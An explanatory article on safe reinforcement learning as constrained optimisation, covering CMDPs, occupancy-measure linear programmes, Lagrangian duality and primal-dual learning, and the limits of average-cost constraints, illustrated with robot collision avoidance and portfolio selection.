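# Safe reinforcement learning as constrained learning, with examples from robot collision avoidance and portfolio selection

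## What safe reinforcement learning asks of a learner

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate measure of harm within bounds. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected return in problems where it is important to perform reasonably well or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Researchers apply it to robots, self-driving cars, medical treatment and finance.

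Ordinary reinforcement learning has no separate measure of harm. At each step, an agent (the program that makes the decisions) observes the current state of its environment, such as a robot's position and speed, and takes an action. It then receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a trip across a warehouse or a year of trading. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the setup is called a Markov decision process.

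Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try actions and see what follows. Because rewards may come much later, it must also work out which earlier actions led to them. It usually does not know the transition probabilities either. While searching for good actions, it therefore also finds bad ones, often by taking them.

The standard objective is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

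$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where π is the policy, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, an agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward, and one with γ = 1 gives all future rewards equal weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

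### Why a high average is not enough

The objective above is an average, so a policy can maximise it and still occasionally lead to disaster. García and Fernández reproduce a small example, published by Matthias Heger in 1994, with three states and two policies, π and μ. The expected return is 311 + 2γ under π and 310 + 2γ under μ, so an agent that maximises the average picks π for one extra unit. But π can return as little as 44 + 2γ, which is 266 units below the minimum return of 310 + 2γ under μ.

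The same thing happens with a robot. Suppose it earns 10 for reaching its goal by a shortcut and 8 by a detour, but one shortcut trip in a hundred ends in a collision, with a reward of −100. The shortcut is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 on average, which is more than 8, so the robot takes it. A designer could reverse the choice by setting the penalty above 190. But to find that figure, the designer would need to know the collision probability and the value of the shortcut, which the agent was supposed to discover.

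Safe reinforcement learning in its constrained form takes the harm out of the reward and gives it a limit of its own:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(\pi)\le d .$$

Here F measures how dangerous the policy is, and d is the limit, the largest value of F allowed. A policy that satisfies every constraint is feasible. With a limit of one collision in a thousand trips, the shortcut is infeasible, however large the reward at the goal. F is often the expected total of a cost, a number that records harm or danger at each step and is separate from the reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cost that equals 1 whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, and it allows several costs at once, each with its own limit. It also assumes that at least one feasible policy exists. This is a substantive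 assumption because a robot with unreliable brakes in a crowded corridor may have no policy that meets a strict limit, apart from standing still.

### Estimating the constraint from data

In a textbook constrained optimisation problem, the solver has formulas for the objective and the constraint and can check whether a candidate satisfies the limit. A learner has to estimate them from samples. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) formalised this difference for prediction problems, where the objective and constraints are averages over unknown probability distributions. They require a solution that, with high probability, is "approximately optimal", meaning its objective is within ε of the best feasible value, and "approximately feasible", meaning each constrained average exceeds its limit by at most ε.

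By their main theorem, if the losses are bounded, the number of samples that suffices grows in proportion to 1/ε², just as it does without constraints. But the resulting policy is only approximately feasible, which means it may exceed a limit by up to ε. If the limit on collisions is 0.001 and ε is 0.01, a policy that collides in 1.1% of episodes counts as approximately feasible, at eleven times the limit. Cutting ε to a tenth of the limit brings 1/ε² to 100 million. Counting collisions takes far fewer samples when checking a single fixed policy, though a learner has to compare many. Even for one policy, it takes about 3,000 runs without a collision to be 95% confident that the true probability is below 0.001.

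Reinforcement learning adds the difficulty that an agent's data depend on its policy, whereas the distributions in Chamon and Ribeiro's prediction problems do not change with what the learner does. Once a robot begins to cut corners, it meets situations that its earlier, more careful trips never produced, and old estimates of the danger no longer apply. In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) treat reinforcement learning as an instance of the same template. They also warn that a theorem about the true averages does not by itself cover a learner that sees only samples, so feasibility needs a separate proof that starts from that data.

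### A robot and an investor

In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied 72 papers, using damage to a robot and losses in a portfolio as motivating examples. They found no general definition of risk in this literature, and the two examples suggest why one is hard to write.

The robot must reach a goal without hitting anything. It will sometimes fail, because its sensors and motors are noisy, so the designer sets a small probability δ that it may not exceed:

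$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr{}_\pi(\text{a collision at any step of the episode})\le\delta .$$

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent form of this constraint, which engineers call a chance constraint. The robot must stay inside a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The total risk allowed depends on whether the limit applies to each obstacle separately or to all of them together. In a simulated navigation task, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) required a safety level of 0.999 for each obstacle separately. With ten obstacles, that would permit a total collision probability of up to 1%.

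The investor divides wealth among assets, observes the market and divides it again. The aim is growth without large losses. With W₀ as the starting wealth and W_T as the final wealth, one version is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log (W_T/W_0)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%}\big(1-W_T/W_0\big)\le d ,$$

where CVaR, conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. If d is 0.2, the investor loses on average no more than a fifth of the starting wealth even in that worst twentieth. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) studies a limit of this kind on the final loss and gives the practical reason for it: regulators and trading desks impose direct limits on losses in bad states of the market.

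In this model, a collision either happens or does not, whereas a financial loss has a size, and the investor cares mostly about that size. The data also differ, because an engineer can run the robot, or a simulation of it, thousands of times, while the investor has only one record of past prices.

### What "provably safe" leaves open

Readers can judge a claim that a policy is provably safe only if they know which quantity the constraint limits, whether the limit applies during training or only to the finished policy, and what the proof assumes.

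It matters whether a safety guarantee covers training or only the finished policy, because some danger comes from chance and some from the agent's ignorance. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that falls into a hole. If the environment involves no randomness, an agent that knows where the hole is can always avoid it, so the risk exists only during exploration, which a proof about the finished policy does not cover. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui record whether each of several dozen algorithms guarantees safety during training, after convergence, or at neither time. Methods that limit total cost usually aim to comply by the end of training, while those that limit the cost of each step typically aim to comply throughout. The survey's table lists no guarantee of either kind for several widely used deep-learning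 algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO).

One way to avoid this problem is to train on recorded data or in a simulator instead of in the real environment, so that bad decisions harm nobody during training. An investor's program that learns from past prices already works this way. The policy can still do harm once it is deployed, because the real market or warehouse may not resemble the one it was trained on.

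*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (2021) describes a trade-off between assumptions and safety that still broadly holds. Some proofs rely on structure in the environment's dynamics or on demonstrations from a user. Methods that use neither typically satisfy the constraints only at convergence, or allow some failures along the way. Mestres and colleagues have eased this trade-off. For a learner that starts from a safe policy, they bound the size of any constraint violation across K updates. The bound is the bias in the learner's estimates plus a term that shrinks as the learner runs more episodes per update. The probability that it holds falls linearly with K, so for 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, the allowed probability of error at each update can be at most 1 in 20,000. The theorem also requires smoothness conditions, and Mestres and colleagues acknowledge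 that the version they ran on a humanoid robot and a small drone does not meet all of their assumptions.

Nearly all of these proofs also assume that someone has specified the right cost and the right limit. If the cost omits some kind of harm, a policy can stay within the limit and still cause that harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) addresses the harder case, in which the learner has to infer both the cost and the limit.

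### How surveys classify the safety criterion

Researchers have disagreed longest about which quantity to limit, or whether to limit one at all. The 2015 survey by García and Fernández divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores, for example by giving it demonstrations or a teacher's advice. Among those that change the objective, they distinguished four criteria:

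| Criterion | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Maximises the return in the worst outcome | Prefers μ to π in Heger's problem |
| Risk-sensitive | Balances return against a measure of risk | Subtracts a multiple of the variance of returns |
| Constrained | Maximises return while other expected measures stay within bounds | Keeps expected damage below a limit |
| Other | Uses measures from financial engineering | Value at risk, a loss that outcomes exceed only with a small chosen probability |

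The worst-case criterion gives full weight to outcomes that almost never occur, although its appeal for a robot is obvious. García and Fernández cite a 2003 test in which Chris Gaskett put a worst-case learner in a world with a cliff and random movement, and found the learner extremely pessimistic.

According to Kushwaha and colleagues, the constrained criterion has since become the prevalent one. Among newer surveys, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) is organised around five questions, including how much training data a safe policy requires, while Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven types of constraint. Four types limit, respectively, the expected total cost, the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the expected cost at each step. The other three must hold with probability 1.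 One of these limits the total cost of an episode, and two limit the cost at every step, either with a fixed limit or with one that changes over time, as a speed limit does along a road. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter types usually bring more safety and less reward.

A policy can satisfy a limit on the probability of failure and still violate the same limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. For example, a robot might enter a forbidden zone in only one episode out of a thousand but then stay stuck there for 50 steps. Its probability of failure is 0.001, which is within a limit of 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.05, which is not. The reverse cannot happen, because the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of them. A limit on the expected number is therefore a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability.

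### Five views of the safety criterion

Under the view of safety with the oldest theory, the learner must keep its expected total cost below a limit. This makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process. Planners can solve small cases exactly using occupancy measures, which give the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action. Duality relates the constrained problem to one with a penalty on cost. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) formulates a portfolio manager's mandate as a constrained problem of this kind. A policy can keep its average cost within the limit and still allow a rare catastrophe, and much of the argument for the rival views is based on this weakness.

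Other researchers consider a constraint unnecessary because they can subtract a penalty for danger from the reward and run any ordinary algorithm. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for an investor. It subtracts a multiple of the CVaR of each period's loss from that period's gain in utility. Someone has to choose the multiple, and the paper notes that the sum of these penalties differs from the CVaR of the total loss at the end.

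For the robot, Mestres and colleagues would limit the probability of failure itself. They show that a suitably chosen cost can enforce this limit, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. Wachi and colleagues add that a limit on the probability of failure is hard to handle directly, so most earlier work approximates it. For the investor, such a limit is too crude because it treats a loss just past the threshold the same as ruin. The natural alternative is to limit the losses in the tail.

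Control engineers often prefer to leave the learner's objective unchanged and put an action filter between the policy and the motors. The filter replaces an unsafe action with a safe one before the robot executes it. In Kushwaha and colleagues' driving example, the filter keeps the car at least a minimum distance from obstacles at every step, whatever action the policy selects. Mestres and colleagues accept that such filters can guarantee the safety of the whole system, but object that a filter does not directly solve the problem of finding the best safe policy.

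## Limiting expected cost with constrained Markov decision processes

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the safety measure F is the expected total of a cost. With a single cost c and limit d, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman had already worked out much of the discounted theory in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994).

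A constrained Markov decision process lets people state a goal and a limit in different units, so nobody has to convert one into the other. A warehouse operator may know that one collision in a hundred trips is tolerable without knowing how many deliveries a collision is worth. An investor can ask for the highest growth possible while limiting the time the portfolio spends more than 10% below its peak to an average of at most five days a year. The alternative is to combine the two quantities in a weighted sum. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that finding the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because there is no simple relation between a weight and the resulting behaviour.

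Stating the limit separately requires the designer to include in the state everything the cost depends on, because the cost at each step may depend only on the current state and action. For the investor's limit, that means including the portfolio's highest value so far.

CMDPs also have a mathematical advantage. They keep most of the structure of an ordinary Markov decision process, whereas adding limits to an optimisation problem often makes it much harder to solve.

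For example, a delivery robot might choose between two routes at the start of each trip. The short route earns an average reward of 10 but ends in a collision 4% of the time, while the long route earns 6 and never ends in a collision. The cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability of a collision, which must not exceed 1%. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its probability of a collision is 0.04p, so p can be at most 0.25. The best policy within the limit takes the short route 25% of the time and has an expected reward of 7.

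### From policies to a linear programme

When a policy makes several decisions in sequence, its expected reward is generally not a linear function of its action probabilities, because each action affects which states are reached later. Suppose a robot has to choose "go" twice in a row to earn a reward of 1, and "stop" ends the trip. A policy that always goes earns 1, and a policy that never goes earns 0. A policy halfway between them, which goes with probability 1/2 at each step, earns 1/4 on average rather than 1/2, because the probabilities of the two actions multiply.

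Occupancy measures get rid of these products. The discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s is

$$\nu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Expected reward is a sum over time steps, but one can just as well group its terms by state and action, which gives

$$(1-\gamma)J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad (1-\gamma)J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

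Both are linear in ν.

Not every set of shares that adds up to 1 belongs to a policy, since a robot cannot spend half its time in a room that it never enters. The shares have to satisfy a flow equation for each state s,

$$\sum_a \nu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\nu(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a'),$$

where μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The left side is the share of time spent in s. On the right are the share that comes from starting there and the share that flows in from the states visited one step earlier. To derive the equation, take the definition of ν, split off the term for t = 0, and write the probability of each later visit to s as a sum over what the agent did one step before. The converse is also true: as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained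 MDPs* (2023) notes, any non-negative numbers that satisfy the flow equations are the occupancy measure of some policy.

The CMDP has now become a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

$$\max_{\nu\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)d\;\text{ and the flow equations.}$$

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) credits this equivalence to Theorem 3.3 of Altman's book. Kushwaha and colleagues omit the factor 1 − γ on the limit in their version, although they scale the shares to add up to 1. At γ = 0.99, a planner that followed their formula literally would use a limit 100 times looser than intended.

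To turn a solution back into a policy, divide each share by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')} .$$

In states with a total occupancy of zero, the policy can choose any action, because it never reaches them. The robot that has to go twice shows why this method works. If we average the occupancy measures of its two extreme policies, instead of the policies themselves, half of the occupancy at the first step is on "go". At the second step, all of it is on "go", because only the policy that always goes reaches that step. Dividing by each state's total gives a policy that goes with probability 1/2 at the first step and probability 1 at the second. Ignoring discounting, this policy earns exactly 1/2.

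The linear programme has one variable for every state-action pair, which limits its use. A robot on a 100 × 100 grid with eight possible headings has 80,000 states. Adding one moving obstacle on the same grid raises this to 800 million. The planner also needs the transition probabilities, which a learner does not have. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore value the programme as proof that CMDPs have exact solutions and as a basis for planning algorithms, not as a method for large problems.

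### Why the best policy may have to randomise

In a CMDP, a policy gains nothing by using the history of an episode, for example by taking more risks after a long stretch without incident. Csaba Szepesvári gives a short proof in the essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Dividing any policy's occupancy measure as above gives a stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Under both policies, the shares of time in each state satisfy the same system of linear equations, which has only one solution because γ is below 1. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure, and so the same expected reward and expected costs. The argument covers only expected totals, and two policies with the same occupancy measure can still spread their costs over episodes very differently.

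The best policy in a constrained Markov decision process may need to randomise, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes the same action whenever it is in the same state. With two routes and a 1% limit, always taking the short route breaks the limit and always taking the long route earns 6, so a policy must randomise to earn 7.

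An optimal policy needs only a little randomness. The linear programme has one constraint for each state and one for each of the n limits, and it has an optimal solution with no more positive entries than constraints. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one positive entry. That leaves at most n extra entries, so the policy randomises in at most n states. With a single limit, the robot needs to randomise in at most one state. Feinberg and Shwartz extended this result to countably many states and some continuous sets of actions in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996). They also found optimal policies that stop randomising after a certain step.

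Many engineers would still prefer deterministic policies. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Szepesvári has a similar worry about accountability, because a pseudorandom number generator can make such a decision reproducible but not easier to explain.

But banning randomness makes the best policy harder to compute. A mixture of two deterministic policies' occupancy measures is usually not the occupancy measure of any deterministic policy, so the set of allowed solutions is not convex and linear programming no longer applies. In *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000), Eugene Feinberg proved that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals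 NP.

The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a classic hard problem that asks whether a traveller can visit every town on a map exactly once and return home. Szepesvári's version goes as follows. Make each of N towns a state and each one-way road an action, and pay the agent 1 every time it leaves home. A deterministic policy that returns home every m steps earns

$$1+\gamma^m+\gamma^{2m}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

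We now add an upper and a lower limit that together force this total to equal 1/(1 − γ^N). With four towns and γ = 1/2, the total has to be 16/15. A loop through three towns gives a total of 8/7 and a policy that never returns gives 1, so both are infeasible. The only feasible deterministic policies are complete tours. A fast test for whether a feasible deterministic policy exists would therefore also be a fast test for whether a given map has a complete tour.

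This construction needs two constraints. With only one limit on expected cost, feasibility is easy to check by minimising the cost as in an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a deterministic solution, and comparing the minimum with the limit. Finding the best deterministic policy is still NP-hard with one limit.

Near-optimal deterministic policies are easier to find than optimal ones. For a single limit, McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that returns a deterministic policy that respects the limit and comes close to the best reward. The algorithm looks for the lowest-cost way to reach a required reward. At every state, the agent has a target for the reward it still has to earn, and it chooses an action and a new target for each possible next state. Rounding the targets keeps their number manageable, and the rounding error affects the reward but not whether the policy respects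 the limit. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends polynomial-time approximation to deterministic policies with several limits, provided that a policy may exceed them slightly.

Tractability also depends on reward and cost sharing one discount factor in the linear programme. Discounting cost makes a late collision count for less than an early one, so a designer may well prefer to discount only reward and count every collision in full. Szepesvári cites another theorem of Feinberg's, by which testing feasibility becomes NP-hard when there are many constraints and each has its own discount factor. If episodes are sure to end, the designer can avoid the problem by leaving both reward and cost undiscounted.

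### Why pricing the constraint loses nothing

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities cannot write down the linear programme. Most algorithms use a Lagrangian instead, which charges a price λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, for each unit of cost above the limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. Let D(λ) be this maximum. Any feasible policy has J_c ≤ d, so L is at least the policy's reward. D(λ) is therefore at least the best feasible reward for every λ ≥ 0. The minimum of D is the tightest such upper bound, and the duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the best feasible reward.

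L equals 10 − 0.03λ if the robot always takes the short route and 6 + 0.01λ if it always takes the long one. D(λ) is the larger of these two numbers. It falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 7 at λ = 100, where the two are equal, and then rises. This minimum equals the expected reward of the best feasible policy, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero whenever the rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, even though the CMDP is not convex in the action probabilities and non-convex problems often have a positive gap. Slater's condition means that some policy satisfies every constraint with a positive margin. The largest available margin is the Slater constant ζ, which is 0.01 in the example because the long route has no collisions and the limit is 1%.

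Their proof uses V(d), the best reward at limit d, which is a form of what optimisation theorists call the perturbation function. For the two routes, V(d) = 6 + 100d until the limit reaches 4%, then stays at 10. By a standard theorem of convex analysis, the gap is zero if Slater's condition holds and V is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. The right multiplier, here 100, is then the slope of a line that touches the graph at the chosen limit and never goes below it.

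It remains to show that V is concave. Let ν₁ and ν₂ be the occupancy measures of optimal policies for two cost limits, d₁ and d₂. The set of occupancy measures is convex (with finitely many states, this follows directly from the linear flow equations), so for any weight w between 0 and 1, the mixture wν₁ + (1 − w)ν₂ is the occupancy measure of some policy. Reward and cost are linear in occupancy, so this policy's reward is wV(d₁) + (1 − w)V(d₂) and its cost is at most wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂. The best policy at that limit has at least as much reward, so V(wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂) ≥ wV(d₁) + (1 − w)V(d₂), which means V is concave.

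Part of the result was already known in 2019. With finitely many states and actions, the CMDP is equivalent to a linear programme, and linear programmes have no duality gap. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a proof of this kind in a few lines. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998) had also shown that, under suitable conditions, the two linear programmes for total costs have no gap between them. Paternain and colleagues' theorem covers continuous states and actions, such as a robot's position and the force of its motors. The theorem concerns unrestricted policies. With neural networks, a gap can reappear, and it depends on how well the networks approximate such policies.

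Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) studies long-run averages per step. In this setting, stationary policies may fail to produce some of the points that the flow equations allow. The missing points all lie on the boundary, and none is a corner. A linear objective always has a maximum at a corner, so stationary policies can still attain the maximum.

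*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that, under additional assumptions, the duality gap is also zero for deterministic policies in continuous spaces. It is enough that the achievable combinations of reward and cost form a convex set, which they can do even though the occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not. This might happen, for example, when a robot's exact starting position varies from trip to trip. The robot can take the short route from a quarter of the positions and the long route from the rest, using its position in place of a coin flip.

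Slater's condition is useful for another reason: it keeps the price finite. At the best multiplier λ\*, no policy scores above the best feasible reward V(d). This includes a policy that earns J and satisfies the constraint by a margin ζ, so J + λ\*ζ ≤ V(d), and hence

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{V(d)-J}{\zeta}.$$

For the long route, the bound is (7 − 6)/0.01 = 100, which equals the multiplier. When even the safest policy barely meets the limit, ζ is small and the multiplier may have to be very large.

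### The primal-dual loop

If the gap is zero, a learner can look for the right price instead of handling the constraint directly. It repeats two steps. The first improves the policy at the current multiplier, using any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the reward r − λc. The second estimates the policy's expected cost and adjusts the multiplier,

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\},$$

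where η is a step size. The price goes up if the cost exceeds the limit and comes down if there is room to spare. Because D(λ) is the maximum of a set of straight lines, it is convex, and a search for its lowest point cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The search involves only one number per constraint, however large the policy is. The difficult part is the policy step, along with the data it takes to estimate the cost.

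With η = 1,000 and a starting price of zero, the loop runs as follows for the two routes:

| Update | Multiplier λ | Score of short route | Score of long route | Route taken | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | Short | +30 |
| 2 | 30 | 9.1 | 6.3 | Short | +30 |
| 3 | 60 | 8.2 | 6.6 | Short | +30 |
| 4 | 90 | 7.3 | 6.9 | Short | +30 |
| 5 | 120 | 6.4 | 7.2 | Long | −10 |
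| 6 | 110 | 6.7 | 7.1 | Long | −10 |
| 7 | 100 | 7.0 | 7.0 | Long (tie) | −10 |
| 8 | 90 | 7.3 | 6.9 | Short | +30 |

From update 4 onwards, the robot repeats the same cycle of four updates forever, choosing the short route in one and the long route in three. On average, it takes the short route a quarter of the time, as the optimal policy does, but its policy is not optimal at any single update. If the engineer stops training after update 4 or 8 and deploys the latest policy, the robot collides on 4% of its trips.

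Szepesvári saw the same oscillation in simulations of a problem with one state and two actions, where only the variable that changed slowly settled at its optimal value. Szepesvári therefore recommends changing the policy slowly and the multiplier fast, and points out that nearly all published methods with two speeds did the reverse, but does not fully analyze this variant. Paternain and colleagues prove that the usual loop converges, but their theorem is about D(λ). In the table, D(λ) stays between 7 and 7.3 from update 4 onwards, close to the true optimum of 7, while the policy keeps switching.

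One remedy is to keep the policies from many updates and draw one at random at the start of each trip. Another is to change the updates so that the latest policy itself converges, as the methods in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* aim to do.

Paternain and colleagues also tried the loop on a small grid, where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The agent received a reward of 10 at the goal and −1 for each step elsewhere. The shortest path crossed the unsafe bridge, but the constraint was to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best path exactly at every update, the duality gap fell almost to zero. With a single gradient step per update, it shrank more slowly. In both cases, the agent learned to take the detour over the safe bridge.

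### What a limit on the average permits

Under the optimal policy for the two routes, the robot takes the short one on a quarter of its trips, and each of those trips carries a 4% risk of collision, four times the limit. Taking the other route on the remaining trips does not make a pedestrian any safer when the robot does take the short one.

The limit applies to the average over runs. In 10,000 trips, the robot takes the short route about 2,500 times and has about 100 collisions, which is the 1% rate the operator asked for. If the operator cares about the total number of collisions, this is the best policy available, and always taking the long route would give up one unit of reward per trip for safety the operator did not request. If no trip may carry a risk above 1%, the operator should set a limit for each route separately, and then only the long route qualifies. Limiting the probability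 of a collision instead of the expected cost would not change the result, because the two are equal in this example.

The expected cost is also averaged over starting points. Suppose half of the robot's trips begin somewhere with only a safe route. On the other half, the robot can take the short route every second time instead of every fourth and still meet the 1% limit, because the safe trips lower the average. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy can be optimal for every distribution of starting states. Szepesvári shows with a two-state example that a CMDP may have no such policy, so a policy designed for one mix of trips may exceed the cost limit, or be needlessly cautious, for another.

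A more serious problem arises when harms differ in size. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a limit of 25 units of cost per episode. The policy incurs no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and 100 units in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within the limit, but one episode in ten costs four times the limit. The multiplier cannot correct this because its update depends only on the average. *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (Geibel, 2006) considers capping the probability that a single run breaks the constraint instead. This policy would fail a 5% cap because it exceeds the limit in 10% of episodes.

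A limit on the average cost also loosely limits the cost of the worst episodes. If costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes cannot average more than ten times the overall mean. A designer who wants the worst tenth to average at most 25 can set the limit on expected cost to 2.5. This guarantees the target but is often much stricter than necessary, so the robot earns less reward than it could.

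Tetteh and Fleming also measured the cost of the worst episodes. They trained five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. The worst tenth of episodes had a mean cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Not all of this is due to the CMDP. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the mean cost over all episodes was also above the limit, at 47 to 87, so those algorithms had not solved the constrained problem. The exception was constrained policy optimisation on the easiest of the three tasks. Its mean cost was 19 and its worst tenth averaged 139, but its return was only 2.9, against more than 25 for the best of the others.

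Stricter constraints did not help on that task either. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of them, including some aimed directly at the worst episodes, and the return collapsed before the worst tenth came within the limit. They had more success with simulated walking and running robots that had a speed limit. On the two tasks where the worst episodes had been most costly, an ordinary Lagrangian method with a lower limit on mean cost brought the worst tenth within the original limit without a collapse in return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differed because episodes that were both safe and rewarding were common for the running robots but rare on the navigation tasks.

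## Whether a single reward can do the work of a constraint

Researchers who subtract a penalty for danger from the reward, instead of setting a limit on danger, can cite Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis in support. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number. If that is right, a separate constraint is never necessary.

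The idea is attractive partly because most reinforcement learning algorithms use a single reward, so a designer who builds the penalty into that reward can use them unchanged. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises the hypothesis but credits it with starting the research behind many of the field's best-known results. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and even attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to them and disputes their view that multi-objective methods are only for special cases.

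There is also a mathematical argument for penalties. Suppose that π maximises J_r − λJ_c for some λ ≥ 0, and that another policy π′ has no more expected cost than π. Then

$$J_r(\pi')\le J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi')\big)\le J_r(\pi).$$

So π earns the most reward of any policy whose cost is at most J_c(π), which means it solves the constrained problem with that limit. A designer can train with ten different weights, plot reward against cost and pick the best compromise without stating a limit. But some limits may fall between the points on the plot.

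### What the reward hypothesis assumes

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A single reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

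| Condition | What it requires of any distributions A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with C in the same proportion never changes which is preferred |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
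| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before A and B scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step |

The first four conditions are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee that every history can be assigned a utility so that the agent prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility. A designer could then reward the agent at each step with the change in utility, but that reward might depend on the whole history so far. The fifth condition ensures that a reward based on the latest step alone is enough. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had used a weaker condition, that the past does not affect preferences between possible futures. Under that condition, a step can also multiply the value of later rewards by more than 1. Bowling and colleagues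 have since published their theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

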